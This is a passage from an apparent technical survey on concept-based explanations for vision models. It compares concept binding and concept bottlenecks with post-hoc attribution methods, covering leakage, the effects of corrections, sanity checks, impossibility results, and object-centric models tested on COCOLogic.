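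The Neural Concept Binder's two symbols for purple could leak information about shape. If most objects with symbol 9 were purple cubes and most with symbol 10 were purple spheres, the choice of symbol would reveal the likely shape, even though a person would name both "purple". Merging the symbols would remove this leak, but a leak through a continuous score could not be fixed so simply. The symbols of 16 blocks have more than enough capacity to carry such information, and a block that mixes colour and size, like block H, makes leaks more likely.

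In a bottleneck model trained all at once, errors in the final answer also change the concept network, which can gradually shift its scores to help the classifier. The Neural Concept Binder avoids this because its classifier can't change the symbols. The classifier can still use any extra information already in them, but it can't add more. *Neural Concept Binder* gives leakage as a reason for using discrete codes but doesn't measure how much remains.

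Another remedy limits which concepts the classifier may use for each answer. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* specifies the allowed connections in advance and reports less leakage. In the example, the model would have no connection from "red" to "cube". This works when people know which concepts are irrelevant, but it can't detect hidden information in a concept that the classifier is allowed to use.

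### Corrections that make the answer worse

Some recent work accepts leakage as the price of accuracy and tries to make it harmless. Many such models give the classifier an extra vector besides the named concepts, to hold whatever the list leaves out. Verghese and colleagues studied whether people can still correct these models safely. They define the harm from correcting a set S of concepts as

η(S) = R(S) − R(∅),

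where R(S) is the average error, or loss, after the correction and R(∅) the loss without any. A positive value means that accurate corrections have made the predictions worse.

The extra vector can cause this even if it holds useful information. Suppose it contains a flag that is 1 whenever the network gets "red" wrong, and the classifier reverses the value of "red" when the flag is 1. Its answers are then always right. If a person corrects "red" but the flag stays at 1, the classifier reverses the correct value and gives a wrong answer.

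Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) proposed two conditions for harmless leakage. The extra vector should contain all the information about the answer that the named concepts lack, and information about each named concept should stay in that concept's own score. Verghese and colleagues proved that these conditions are not enough by constructing examples that satisfy the second condition exactly and come arbitrarily close to satisfying the first, yet in which a correction does arbitrarily large harm. The proof does not establish that such cases are common.

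To see how often corrections do harm in practice, they used the photographs of 200 bird species that Koh and colleagues had used to test bottleneck models. They trained models on 80 different selections of 50 concepts from the 312 available, then replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, one at a time, in 512 random orders. The corrections did more harm to models whose concepts left out more information about the species.

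One existing remedy trains the model to give good answers when all its concepts are correct. With this training, making all the corrections lowered the loss by 0.0019 on average, whereas before it had raised the loss by 0.0198. But in 91.2 per cent of the orders of correction, the loss was above its starting value at some point, so a person who stopped there would have been better off correcting nothing.

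Verghese and colleagues therefore added a penalty for each step that makes the prediction worse:

L = average of max(0, loss after the next correction − loss before it).

If the loss rises from 0.40 to 0.55 after one correction and falls to 0.30 after a second, the older method uses only the final 0.30. The new penalty adds 0.15 for the first step. During training, the new method samples steps at random because 50 concepts have 2⁵⁰ possible sets of corrections. The penalty can change the classifier and the extra vector but not the concept predictions, so the model can't reduce it by making those predictions less accurate.

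With both methods, the share of orders that included a point where the corrections did harm fell from 91.2 to 51.4 per cent, and the average largest increase in loss fell from 0.0054 to 0.0004. The remaining harm was usually tiny, and accuracy on the species stayed at about 78 per cent. The test used random orders and perfectly accurate corrections, so it doesn't show what happens when people choose the concepts themselves or make mistakes.

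A partial correction can do harm even without an extra vector. Verghese and colleagues point out that changing one concept without changing related ones can create a combination the classifier never saw in training. This could easily happen with the Neural Concept Binder, whose explanation of the large grey cube included grey in four blocks. Replacing only C4 with a symbol for blue would give the classifier an object that is blue in one block and grey in three others. Changing all four blocks at once would be safer, for example by copying their symbols from a real blue object of the same size and shape.

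## How concept binding compares with post-hoc attribution

A classifier might recognise the large grey cube of CLEVR-Hans3's first class by its colour or by its shape. A heat map, which shades each part of an image by its importance for the answer, highlights the cube in both cases. A concept-based explanation can tell the two cases apart by scoring "grey" and "cube" separately, provided the symbols for both concepts are right.

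A simple way to make a heat map is to cover one object at a time and record how far the output falls. Let classifier A output 1 if the image contains a grey object, and classifier B output 1 if it contains a cube. In an image of a grey cube and a red sphere, covering the cube lowers both outputs from 1 to 0, and covering the sphere changes neither, so the two maps are identical. If the cube were painted red, A's output would fall to 0 and B's would stay at 1, which would distinguish the classifiers. When each object has its own row of concepts, this test only requires replacing "grey" with "red" in the cube's row.

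Comparing maps from many images can also help. If A's maps highlight grey spheres too, colour is the likely reason. But this requires images with grey objects of other shapes and a viewer who notices the pattern. Stammer and colleagues found that their image network's heat maps on CLEVR-Hans3 were too ambiguous to show whether it had learned the rules about two objects. Its test results were more informative, suggesting that the grey of class 1 misled it but the metal of class 2 did not.

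### What each method computes

The simplest heat maps show the gradient at each pixel, which is how fast the class score would change if that pixel's value changed slightly. Variants multiply the gradient by the pixel's value, average it over noisy copies of the image (SmoothGrad), or average it along a path from a blank image (integrated gradients).

Grad-CAM, which produced the heat maps in the CLEVR-Hans3 experiments, works on a coarser scale. The last convolutional layer of an image network produces a set of grids, and each grid records where one learned feature occurs in the image. Grad-CAM gives each grid Aᵏ a weight αₖ, which is the average gradient of the class score over that grid, and computes

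heat map = max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ).

Suppose one feature responds to grey and another to cubes, and both have the value 2 at the grey cube and 0 elsewhere. A classifier that uses only colour has weights of 1 and 0, so the map's value at the cube is 1 × 2 + 0 × 2 = 2. A classifier that uses only shape has weights of 0 and 1, which also gives 2. The two classifiers therefore produce the same map, even though their weights differ. Someone who looked at the weights would still have to find out what each feature stands for.

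Perturbation methods change the input and run the model again. RISE covers many random combinations of regions and estimates from the outputs which regions matter. LIME fits a small linear model to the outputs for altered copies of the input and uses its coefficients as an explanation. These methods need only the model's outputs, so they also work on models whose weights are not public.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. Applied to a model with n features, the value of feature j is

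φⱼ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × (v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)),

where S runs over all sets of features that exclude j, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are present. This is the average effect of adding feature j, taken over all orders in which one could add the features. Suppose a classifier's output is 0 without "grey" or "cube", 0.6 with grey alone, 0.1 with cube alone and 0.9 with both. Adding grey first raises the output by 0.6, and adding it second raises it by 0.8, so its Shapley value is 0.7. The value of cube is (0.1 + 0.3)/2 = 0.2.

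The number of feature sets doubles with each added feature. A computer can try all 32,768 sets of fifteen concepts, but an image has far too many pixels for this. SHAP, the usual software for Shapley values, therefore masks groups of pixels in images and estimates the values from a sample of sets.

Been Kim and colleagues introduced a method for testing named concepts in 2018, called TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors). To test "grey", a person collects pictures of grey objects and a set of random pictures, and runs both through the trained network. A linear classifier learns to separate the two groups by their activations in one layer. The direction perpendicular to its boundary, v, is the concept direction for grey. For each image of a class, the method then computes

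sensitivity = ∇h(a) · v,

where a is the image's activation vector and h is the part of the network that turns it into a class score. If the sensitivity is positive for 90 of 100 images, the TCAV score is 0.9. The method can test grey and cube separately, but only if someone thinks of both concepts and finds suitable examples. If most of the grey examples are cubes, the direction for grey will contain some cube as well.

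A sparse autoencoder finds candidate concepts without examples. It is a small network that turns an activation vector x from the model under study into a longer list of features z, most of them zero, and rebuilds x from them:

z = ReLU(xW), x̂ = zD.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and each row of D is the direction that one feature contributes. Training minimises ‖x − zD‖² plus a penalty on the number or size of the active features. Someone then has to look at examples to find out what each feature means, as with the Neural Concept Binder's clusters.

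Most of these methods do not record which object a concept belongs to. A heat map gives only a location, and a concept direction computed from a whole image gives only an attribute. A sparse autoencoder that runs on whole images would find the same concepts if two objects swapped colours. If it runs on one patch at a time, "grey" and "cube" may be active on the same patch, which records the pairing there. Something else, such as slots, must still determine which patches form one object.

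The concept learner for CLEVR-Hans3 combines a location with an attribute. It scores the concepts, selects the objects with at least one score above a threshold, and displays their slot attention maps. The user can see, for example, that grey mattered and which cube it came from.

### Sanity checks with random networks

A heat map can look convincing even if it depends little on the network it is supposed to explain. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested for this in two ways. First, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, step by step from the output to the input, and recomputed the maps after each step. This took 17 steps for Inception v3, which classifies photographs. Second, they trained networks on shuffled labels until training accuracy exceeded 95 per cent. Such a network has memorised arbitrary answers, so its maps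 should differ from those of a network trained on the real labels.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, failed because its maps hardly changed even when all the weights were random. Integrated gradients had mixed results. After several blocks of layers had been randomized, the signs of its scores no longer agreed with the original ones, but the outline of a bird was still visible. The outline remained because the method multiplies gradients by the input, and multiplying a picture by random numbers produces a noisy version of the picture. An edge detector, which uses no trained network, produced maps that looked much like some of the explanations.

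*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later showed that these results depend on the images and the task. Its modified tests included images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation and plain gradients both passed these tests, so the tests are no basis for preferring one method to the other.

Passing the test shows only that a map depends on the weights. The map can still rank the regions in the wrong order, and even a correct ranking doesn't separate colour from shape.

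### Impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies attribution methods that are complete and linear, two properties that people often consider desirable. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on a baseline. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

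The difficulty appears even in a model with a single feature, x. If the baseline is x = 0 and the input is x = 1, completeness requires the score of x to equal the output at 1 minus the output at 0. The table describes four models, and in each one the last trend continues beyond x = 1.

| Output between x = 0 and x = 1 | Score of x | Effect of raising x slightly above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily from 0 to 1 | 1 | Output rises |
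| Rises from 0 to 1 by x = 0.5, then stays level | 1 | No effect |
| Rises from 0 to 2 by x = 0.5, then falls to 1 | 1 | Output falls |
| Rises from 0 to 1 by x = 0.5, then falls back to 0 | 0 | Output falls |

In the first three models, x has the same score, but the outputs respond differently when x changes. In the fourth, x has a score of zero although the output depends on it. Linearity extends the problem to many features, because one can build a model by adding up functions like these.

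The main theorem concerns a user who relies on the scores alone to decide between two ways a model might behave near an input. If the models under consideration can include simple functions made of straight pieces, as neural networks can, then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

The detection rate and the false alarm rate are both worst cases over all the models. For example, if a test has at least a 90 per cent chance of detecting each model that responds to a feature, it also has a false alarm rate of about 90 per cent or more for some model that doesn't. A user could do equally well by ignoring the scores and guessing.

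A worst case might be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. For one family of simple polynomials with a randomly drawn coefficient, the sign of the score was wrong between 25 and 50 per cent of the time. They then trained ten networks on each of eight standard data sets and used attribution scores to judge whether raising a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the five tabular data sets, but every method was close to guessing on the three image sets.

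The image results are weaker evidence against heat maps than they seem. Bilodeau and colleagues treated each pixel as a feature and changed it by up to 10 per cent of its range, a change that hardly affects most classifiers. People usually use heat maps to find out which object matters, and this experiment didn't test that.

Their alternative is to change the feature many times and observe the output. Assume that the output never changes faster than L times the feature. If changes of up to δ in the feature can move the output by at least ε, the probability of discovering this with n random trials is at least

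1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, each trial has a 40 per cent chance of success, and five trials give a 92 per cent chance of finding the effect. But the number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of features that have to be changed together. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that the same test needs about 20,000 trials for ten pixels of a watermark.

This kind of test takes much less computation with concept codes. If an object has 16 blocks, each with up to 50 possible symbols, there are at most 16 × 49 = 784 ways to change one symbol, and a classifier that reads the symbols can process all of them quickly. Changing two blocks at once, which may be necessary when several blocks encode grey, gives up to 288,120 combinations. A small classifier can still process these, although many of them would describe objects that don't occur in the data.

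### Birds with removable parts

Testing an explanation is easier when one can alter the image in a controlled way. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) introduced 50 species of artificial birds, each with its own combination of beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. Its program can draw the same bird with any part missing, and the resulting drop in the class score estimates that part's importance. Parts could be randomly removed from half of the training images, so the networks had already been trained on birds without wings or a beak.

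The evaluation covered 24 combinations of network and explanation method, including several networks with built-in explanations. Completeness measures whether the highlighted parts are the ones the answer needs, with a deduction for irrelevant parts. Correctness compares the ranking of the parts by score with their ranking by measured drop. Contrastivity measures whether explanations for two species highlight the parts that belong to each. The table shows a selection of the results.

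| Network | Explanation | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Integrated gradients | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| ResNet-50 | Integrated gradients | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.98 |
| VGG16 | Grad-CAM | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| ResNet-50 | Grad-CAM | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| Vision transformer | RISE | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| BagNet | Built in | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.99 |
| ProtoPNet | Built in | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.46 |

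A correctness of 0.5 means the two orders are unrelated, so the 0.59 for integrated gradients corresponds to a rank correlation of only 0.18, and the highest value, 0.79, to 0.58. The methods were usually good at finding the relevant parts but much worse at ranking them. The same method could do well on one network and badly on another, so a good result for Grad-CAM on VGG16 is not a reason to trust it on ResNet-50.

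Building the explanation into the network did not guarantee a better result. BagNet, which classifies small pieces of the image separately and adds up the evidence, had the best overall score. ProtoPNet, which matches patches of the image with stored patches from the training data, had the lowest correctness of any method with a defined score. Only 510 of 1,000 matches were between patches that touched the same part of the bird. The Neural Concept Binder compares blocks of object codes instead of patches, but it also explains its codes by their similarity to stored examples, so those similarities need checking too.

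The measured drops only approximate how important each part is. If a network can identify a species by either its beak or its tail, removing one of them may have little effect, so both will seem unimportant. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats each part as if the network processed it separately. The benchmark also removes whole parts, so even a perfect score would not show whether a method can distinguish a wing's colour from its shape.

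### Do sparse autoencoder features cover a whole attribute?

Sparse autoencoders are a closer alternative to concept binding than heat maps are, because they can in principle separate a wing's colour from its shape. They could replace a colour block only if their features covered all the colours and someone knew which features belong together. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) examined both conditions in the 2024 language model Llama 3.1-8B.

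In this model's activations, the values of many attributes lie along curves or surfaces. The days of the week form a loop, and colours form a curved surface on which hue runs in a circle. A sparse autoencoder could represent the loop of days with a small, fixed group of features that are active for every day. Or it could use different features for different parts of the loop, such as one for the part around Monday and another for the part around Thursday.

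Bhalla and colleagues trained five kinds of sparse autoencoder on 500 million tokens of text, with 8 or 16 times as many features as the activations have dimensions. None of them represented curves compactly. They needed far more features to rebuild a curve than the number of dimensions it occupied, and the features overlapped and partly duplicated each other. For the attribute "year", most autoencoders had some features that followed the last digit and others that followed the decade. No single feature covered the whole attribute, and a person looking at one might not realise that it related to years.

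Gandhi and colleagues cite this result as a reason for using blocks in LinSlot, since a colour block has to represent every colour. They also consider arranging the features in groups from the start, which is the subject of *Structuring Sparsity* (2026). They object that this approach assumes only a few attributes are present at a time, whereas every object in their model has a colour, a shape and a size.

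This contrast is partly one of degree, because the Neural Concept Binder also splits attributes into pieces. For example, it has two symbols for purple. But its symbols are grouped into blocks, so a user who finds one colour usually knows where to look for the others.

Researchers can also group the features of a sparse autoencoder after training. The directions of the features were a poor guide to which ones belong together, but patterns of joint activity recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias. Features for different days of the week, for example, are rarely active together, which is a sign that they are values of one attribute. Bhalla and colleagues call grouping after training unreliable because some features take part in several attributes. Images with several objects would also make grouping harder, because red and blue exclude each other for one object but often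 occur in the same scene. A separate code for each object would therefore make grouping by joint activity easier.

The experiments show that a sparse autoencoder can reconstruct activations well without dividing them into the units people want. The analysis included only autoencoders that explained more than 85 per cent of the variance. The experiments used a language model, so they are not direct evidence about image networks.

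### The case for post-hoc methods

The main advantage of post-hoc methods is that they work on models people already use. Someone with a trained classifier can compute a gradient map in one backward pass, without changing the classifier or its accuracy. With concept binding, the user has to train an encoder and then a new classifier that takes the encoder's symbols as input. The new classifier may be less accurate, as Koh and colleagues' concept bottleneck was on photographs of birds.

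Some post-hoc methods also require a lot of computation or preparation. Hesse and colleagues estimate that evaluating RISE on 2,500 images would take about 50 hours on a powerful GPU, or more than a minute per image. Sparse autoencoders must be trained separately, and TCAV requires pictures of each concept. However, none of these methods alters the original model, and a user can discard an unhelpful explanation and try another.

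Heat maps can also reveal features that nobody thought to include in a list of concepts. If a network diagnoses disease from a watermark on an x-ray, a map may highlight the watermark. A concept-based model without a watermark concept could only use the watermark through leakage, and its explanation would then attribute the diagnosis to some other concept. Object-based models have a similar limitation. LinSlot, for example, does not explicitly represent the background or properties of the whole image, such as lighting.

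The grey cube is a hard case for heat maps because the confounder and the relevant shape are in the same place. Stammer and colleagues compared their data set with five earlier confounded ones. In four of those, including one of skin cancer photographs, the confounder occupied its own region, so a heat map can expose it without any codes for objects or attributes.

### Attribution inside concept-based models

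Concept binding still needs attribution, since its explanations also rely on integrated gradients. Scoring symbols instead of pixels makes the result easier to understand, but the weaknesses of integrated gradients remain.

One weakness is particular to concept codes. Integrated gradients follow a path from a row of zeros to the object's actual row, passing through values such as "half grey" that never occur in the data. Suppose x is 1 for grey objects, y is 1 for cubes, and two classifiers compute

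g₁ = xy and g₂ = x²y.

g₁ and g₂ give the same output for every real object, since 1² = 1 and 0² = 0. For a grey cube, grey and cube each score 0.5 under g₁. Under g₂, the gradients along the path are 2α² for grey and α² for cube, which integrate to scores of 0.67 and 0.33. A user would conclude that g₂ relies more on colour, although no change to an object could make the two classifiers' outputs differ. Shapley values with the same baseline avoid this problem because they evaluate the classifiers only at inputs of 0 and 1, so grey and cube each score 0.5 under both.

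The impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues assumes features with a continuous range, and they say it extends to features with more than a few distinct values. It therefore doesn't apply directly to entries that are only 0 or 1. The example shows that such entries don't protect fully, and it is sensible to check the scores by replacing symbols one at a time.

Concept explanations also don't explain the encoder's output. "The object is grey" may explain the classifier's answer, but not why the encoder assigned the symbol for grey. If the encoder had learned to recognise grey from an object's shadow, the explanation would still contain only the word "grey". In their experiments on CLEVR-Hans3, Stammer and colleagues concentrated on errors in the classifier and assumed that the encoder's concepts and attention maps were nearly perfect.

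Attribution is useful for checking this earlier step. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu and colleagues (2021) used post-hoc methods to find which parts of the image individual concept predictions relied on, and found that the concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the image. A network can predict a bird's wing colour without using the wing if it recognises the species from the head and has learned which wing colour goes with that species. Such a prediction is accurate for typical birds but will be wrong for a bird with unusually coloured wings.

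The sanity checks and FunnyBirds results also apply to this audit, because a misplaced heat map may reflect a fault in the map rather than in the concept predictor. Covering the wing is a more direct test. If the network still predicts the same wing colour with equal confidence, it must be using something other than the wing.

Slots make this easier to investigate, because the attention weights show which patches contributed directly to each slot. The image network has usually mixed information from neighbouring patches before slot attention begins, so a slot can also contain information from patches with low weights. The weights also apply to the whole slot, so they can't show whether the symbol for colour depends on the cube's surface or its shadow when the slot's patches cover both.

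### What each explanation lets people change

A heat map describes a model's behaviour, so editing the map doesn't change the model. To correct the model, a person can mark regions as relevant or irrelevant and retrain it with a penalty for relying on the irrelevant ones, or cover the misleading region in the training images. Either approach can remove a dependence on a watermark. For the grey cube, covering the region would remove the shape along with the colour, and penalising reliance on the wrong regions barely improved accuracy on CLEVR-Hans3.

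A concept direction allows a more specific edit. If a is an activation vector and v is a direction for grey with a length of 1, then

a′ = a − (a · v)v

removes the component of a along v. The rest of the network continues from a′ without retraining. When a describes the whole image, the edit removes grey from all the objects at once. LinSlot's experiments on adding attribute directions to slots use similar arithmetic on a single object's vector, so the cube can change colour while the sphere stays as it is. The precision comes mostly from the slot, since the arithmetic is equally simple in both cases.

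Features from a sparse autoencoder can serve as directions too, but changing one feature at a time may produce an activation unlike any the model normally has. Suppose hues lie on a circle with a radius of 1, with red at (1, 0) and yellow at (0, 1). Adding the yellow feature to a red object gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle, 1.41 from the centre. Changing red to yellow also requires reducing red. Bhalla and colleagues suggest this is one reason steering a model with single features is often ineffective. When they instead moved activations from the average for Wednesday towards the average for Thursday, the model's outputs changed smoothly.

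Results from *AxBench*, a 2025 benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues, are also unfavourable to single features. It compared ways of steering language models towards a given concept, and asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than any method that changed the activations. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive with the best methods at steering or at detecting concepts. The prompting result doesn't carry over to image classifiers, which have no prompt, but the detection result is a reason not to assume that a feature with a plausible name is an accurate detector.

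The Neural Concept Binder replaces a whole block with a stored vector, which removes the old colour and adds the new one. A stored exemplar comes from a real object, so the block's new value could have occurred during the decoder's training, but its combination with the object's other blocks may still be unusual.

#### Finding information and changing it

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested the plausible idea that a model should be edited where it stores the relevant information. It studied facts in language models using causal tracing. This method adds noise to the words that name the subject of a fact, so that the model no longer gives the right answer, then restores the original activations in one place at a time. If restoring a layer brought back the answer, earlier researchers took this as evidence that the layer stores the fact and is a good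 place to edit it.

When Hase and colleagues edited different layers to replace one fact with another, the tracing results were of essentially no use for predicting which layer would work best. The choice of layer itself predicted success far better. In one variant of the editing task, success was somewhat related to the tracing results, but this relation was small by comparison.

Later studies disagree about how far this result extends. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo et al., 2024) found that edits to components that look up a fact held up better when the question was in another format, and were harder to reverse by further training, than edits to components chosen mainly for their effect on the output. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) gave an example in which well-optimised edits at random locations could be as effective as training the full model.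 A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the information was stored in the edited place.

These studies concern facts in language models, but the distinction also matters for concepts in images. A high attribution score for grey doesn't guarantee that removing grey will fix the classifier, because the classifier may get the same information elsewhere. Concept binding reduces the search to a limited set of symbols and lets a user test each change directly. However, a user who removes only the highest-scoring symbol may leave other symbols for grey in place.

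The table compares concept binding with two groups of post-hoc methods.

| | Heat maps and Shapley values | Concept directions and sparse autoencoders | Concept binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training needs | None for the model; some methods need many runs per image | None for the model; a linear classifier or an autoencoder, plus examples or inspection | A new encoder, a set of clusters and a new classifier |
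| Scope | Most trained models, including the path from pixels to answer | Trained models whose activations are accessible | Models that use the codes; the explanation starts after the encoder |
| Specificity | Regions, or concepts if the model takes them as input | Attributes, usually without a link to an object | Attributes of individual objects, if slots and blocks separate them |
| Faithfulness | Varies with the method and network; rankings of parts were weak in the tests of Hesse and colleagues | Depends on the examples; features may cover only part of an attribute | Users can test symbols by replacing them, but scores still rely on attribution and codes may leak |
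| Means of editing | Retraining with marked regions or altered images | Changing activations, often for the whole image | Changing an object's symbols, the retrieval corpus or the classifier's inputs |

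## Concept binding in photographs and pretrained models

Stammer and colleagues evaluated the Neural Concept Binder only on CLEVR-type scenes, where each object has one colour and stands on a plain background. Separating the objects, which is the method's first step, is much harder in photographs because regions of similar colour often don't coincide with objects.

Suppose a photograph shows a person in a black and white striped shirt and black trousers in front of a white wall, with black as 0 and white as 1, and each slot can paint its region in only one shade. A slot that covers the whole shirt has its lowest error at a grey of 0.5, with a squared error of 0.25 at every pixel. If one slot covers the black stripes and the trousers, and another covers the white stripes and the wall, the error is zero. Real decoders can paint more than one shade per slot, but grouping regions by colour is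 still a quick way to reduce the error. Tian, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *ContextFusion and Bootstrap* that changes of colour or texture in the background can also be more prominent than the objects, so the slots divide up the background instead.

Photographs can also be divided into objects in more than one correct way. A person wearing a hat could count as one object or two. If the person and the hat share a slot, the concept "red" in that slot doesn't show which of them is red. If they have separate slots, the model needs some other way to record that this person is wearing this hat.

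### Reconstructing features instead of pixels

*Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning* (2022), by Seitzer and colleagues, introduced DINOSAUR, which keeps slot attention but changes what the model has to reconstruct. It uses DINO, an image transformer that learned without labels to give similar features to altered copies of the same picture. The slots must reproduce DINO's features for each patch instead of the pixels, so the loss is

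L = ‖y − h‖²,

where h stands for the DINO features and y for the features that the decoder computes from the slots.

This helps because DINO's features vary less within an object than pixels do. Suppose a single number described each patch, 0.8 for every patch on the striped shirt and 0.2 for every patch on the trousers. A slot for the shirt alone would have no error. A slot that covered equal numbers of shirt and trouser patches would do best with 0.5, for a squared error of 0.09 per patch. The grouping with the lowest error now follows the clothes rather than the stripes.

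The simpler of DINOSAUR's two decoders copies each slot to every patch position and adds a code for the position. A small network, the same for all slots, then outputs a predicted feature vector ŷₖ and a score for how strongly slot k claims the patch. A softmax over the slots turns the scores into masks mₖ, and the reconstruction is

y = Σₖ mₖŷₖ.

The other decoder is a transformer that predicts each patch's features in turn from the slots and the preceding patches. Seitzer and colleagues used it for photographs but recommend trying the simpler decoder first on new data.

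On the rendered scenes of MOVi-C and MOVi-E, ordinary slot attention did about as well as cutting the image into regular blocks. It did worse than k-means clustering of the DINO features, so those features already contain much of the information needed to find objects. On photographs, slot attention's regions no longer followed the content of the image. Larger slot attention models still did worse than DINOSAUR, which found objects in both kinds of image.

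Changing the target also changes what a slot contains, because a slot only needs enough information to reproduce DINO's features. If DINO gives a red mug and a blue mug nearly the same features, a slot can omit the colour with little increase in training error. This is a risk for concept binding because DINO learns to ignore differences between altered copies of an image, and so may discard attributes a user wants to read. The features of two people may also be similar enough for both to end up in one slot. To detect this kind of grouping by class, Seitzer and colleagues scored the masks separately against individual objects and whole classes.

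Later systems use slots to edit real images. *Learning Object-Centric Representations Based on Slots in Real World Scenarios* (Akan, 2025) added slots to a pretrained image generator, with a separate vector for the background and style. The video version can remove, replace or insert objects. These edits change whole objects and don't require separate codes for colour and shape.

#### Attribute blocks for photographs of people

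Kim and Eom (2026), in *Disentangled Concept Representation for Text-to-image Person Re-identification*, divided slots into blocks for photographs. Their system, DiCo, searches a collection of photographs for a person who matches a written description. Each slot is meant to represent a body region, such as the upper body or the shoes, and its blocks are meant to represent attributes such as colour and texture. As in the Systematic Binder, each block has its own recurrent network and a memory of prototypes.

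The image and the text use the same initial slots and prototype memories. Training brings the whole image closer to its description, each image slot closer to the text slot with the same number, and each image block closer to the corresponding text block. A description such as "red shirt with stripes" can therefore influence how the blocks divide up the information. But the training objective doesn't require any particular block to represent colour, and an image block and its text block could match well even if both mix colour and texture.

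Kim and Eom report results competitive with the best systems on three collections. This is evidence that the design works for searching photographs, but it doesn't establish that each block holds one attribute. The blocks are weighted averages of prototypes, so DiCo uses soft binding and has no list of discrete symbols for a user to edit.

### Object-Centric Concept Bottlenecks

*Object-Centric Concept-Bottlenecks* (2025), by Steinmann and colleagues at Darmstadt, handles photographs differently, by combining a pretrained object detector with a pretrained system that describes pictures in words. It learns no slots or blocks, and only the final classifier needs training.

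The detector proposes boxes and gives each a confidence score for whether it contains an object. With Mask R-CNN, a detector trained on COCO, the system discards boxes that score below 0.2 or cover less than 1 per cent or more than 85 per cent of the image. If the area two boxes share is more than half of the area they cover together, it keeps only the box with the higher score. It then crops the image to each of the k highest-scoring boxes that remain.

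SpLiCE, which Usha Bhalla and colleagues introduced in 2024, describes the full image and each crop. It starts from the vector z that CLIP computes for a picture and approximates it by a weighted sum of CLIP's vectors for a few words. In its basic form, the method looks for non-negative weights w that minimise

‖z − Σⱼ wⱼcⱼ‖² + λ Σⱼ wⱼ,

where cⱼ is the vector for word j. The second term makes every word costly, so most weights become zero. If the word vectors were perpendicular and had a length of 1, each weight would be the word's dot product with z minus λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.4 and dot products of 0.6 for "dog", 0.3 for "leash" and 0.1 for "grass", the weights would be 0.4, 0.1 and 0. The vectors of real words overlap, so a computer has to find the weights jointly.

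The system combines the weights from the full image and the crops into one list, and a linear layer computes a score for each class from that list. A user can see which words contributed to the decision. In one example, the crops added a fork and a wine glass that were missing from the description of the full image. In another, they showed that there were two pelicans.

Unlike the Neural Concept Binder's symbols, these concepts have names from the start, but the names are only as reliable as CLIP, and labels from such models can differ from those of experts. Steinmann and colleagues found that crops sometimes produced irrelevant words, especially when the object was small. A rectangular crop can also include parts of other objects, so "red" in the description of a dog may refer to the sofa behind it.

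#### COCOLogic

To test whether objects help, Steinmann and colleagues created COCOLogic, a set of COCO photographs in ten classes, each defined by a logical rule about the objects in the image.

| Class | Rule | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Occupied Interior | A couch or chair, and a person | 8,252 |
| Empty Seat | A couch or chair, and no person | 4,954 |
| Leash vs Licence | A dog or a car, but not both | 4,188 |
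| Odd Ride Out | Exactly one of bicycle, motorcycle, car and bus | 3,570 |
| Rural Animal Scene | A cow, horse or sheep, and no person | 2,965 |
| Personal Transport | A person, and either a bicycle or a car | 279 |
| Breakfast Guests | A bowl, and a dog, cat, horse, cow or sheep | 169 |
| Pair of Pets | Exactly two of cat, dog and bird | 56 |
| Ambiguous Pairs | Either a cat or a dog, and either a bicycle or a motorcycle | 36 |
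| Animal Meets Traffic | A horse, cow or sheep, and a car, bus or traffic light | 24 |

The set excludes images that satisfy more than one rule. For example, a photograph with a car but no dog or other vehicle satisfies both "Leash vs Licence" and "Odd Ride Out".

The five largest classes contain 98 per cent of the images. If the test images have the same mix, a program that always answers "Occupied Interior" is right about 34 per cent of the time, and misclassifying every image in the three smallest classes lowers accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

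The rules are more complex than ordinary labels, but each depends only on which categories are present in the image, so a correct list of those categories is enough to determine the class. No rule mentions a colour, material or other attribute, so the rules don't test whether a model ties attributes to objects. Crops can still help by making the objects easier to detect.

#### What the objects add

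The table gives percentage accuracy for COCOLogic and for SUN397, a dataset of scenes such as deserts and mountains. The other three columns give mean average precision for tasks where an image can have several labels. One of these tasks uses COCO's individual categories, and another uses its broader groups.

| Model | COCOLogic | PASCAL VOC | COCO, broad | COCO, individual | SUN397 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
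| Full image only | 58.8 | 82.4 | 84.7 | 59.2 | 74.8 |
| Full image, more words | 60.0 | 82.9 | 86.3 | 61.7 | 74.9 |
| With objects from SAM | 62.4 | 84.4 | 86.9 | 63.3 | 75.1 |
| With objects from Mask R-CNN | 68.8 | 85.8 | 87.3 | 64.1 | 75.3 |

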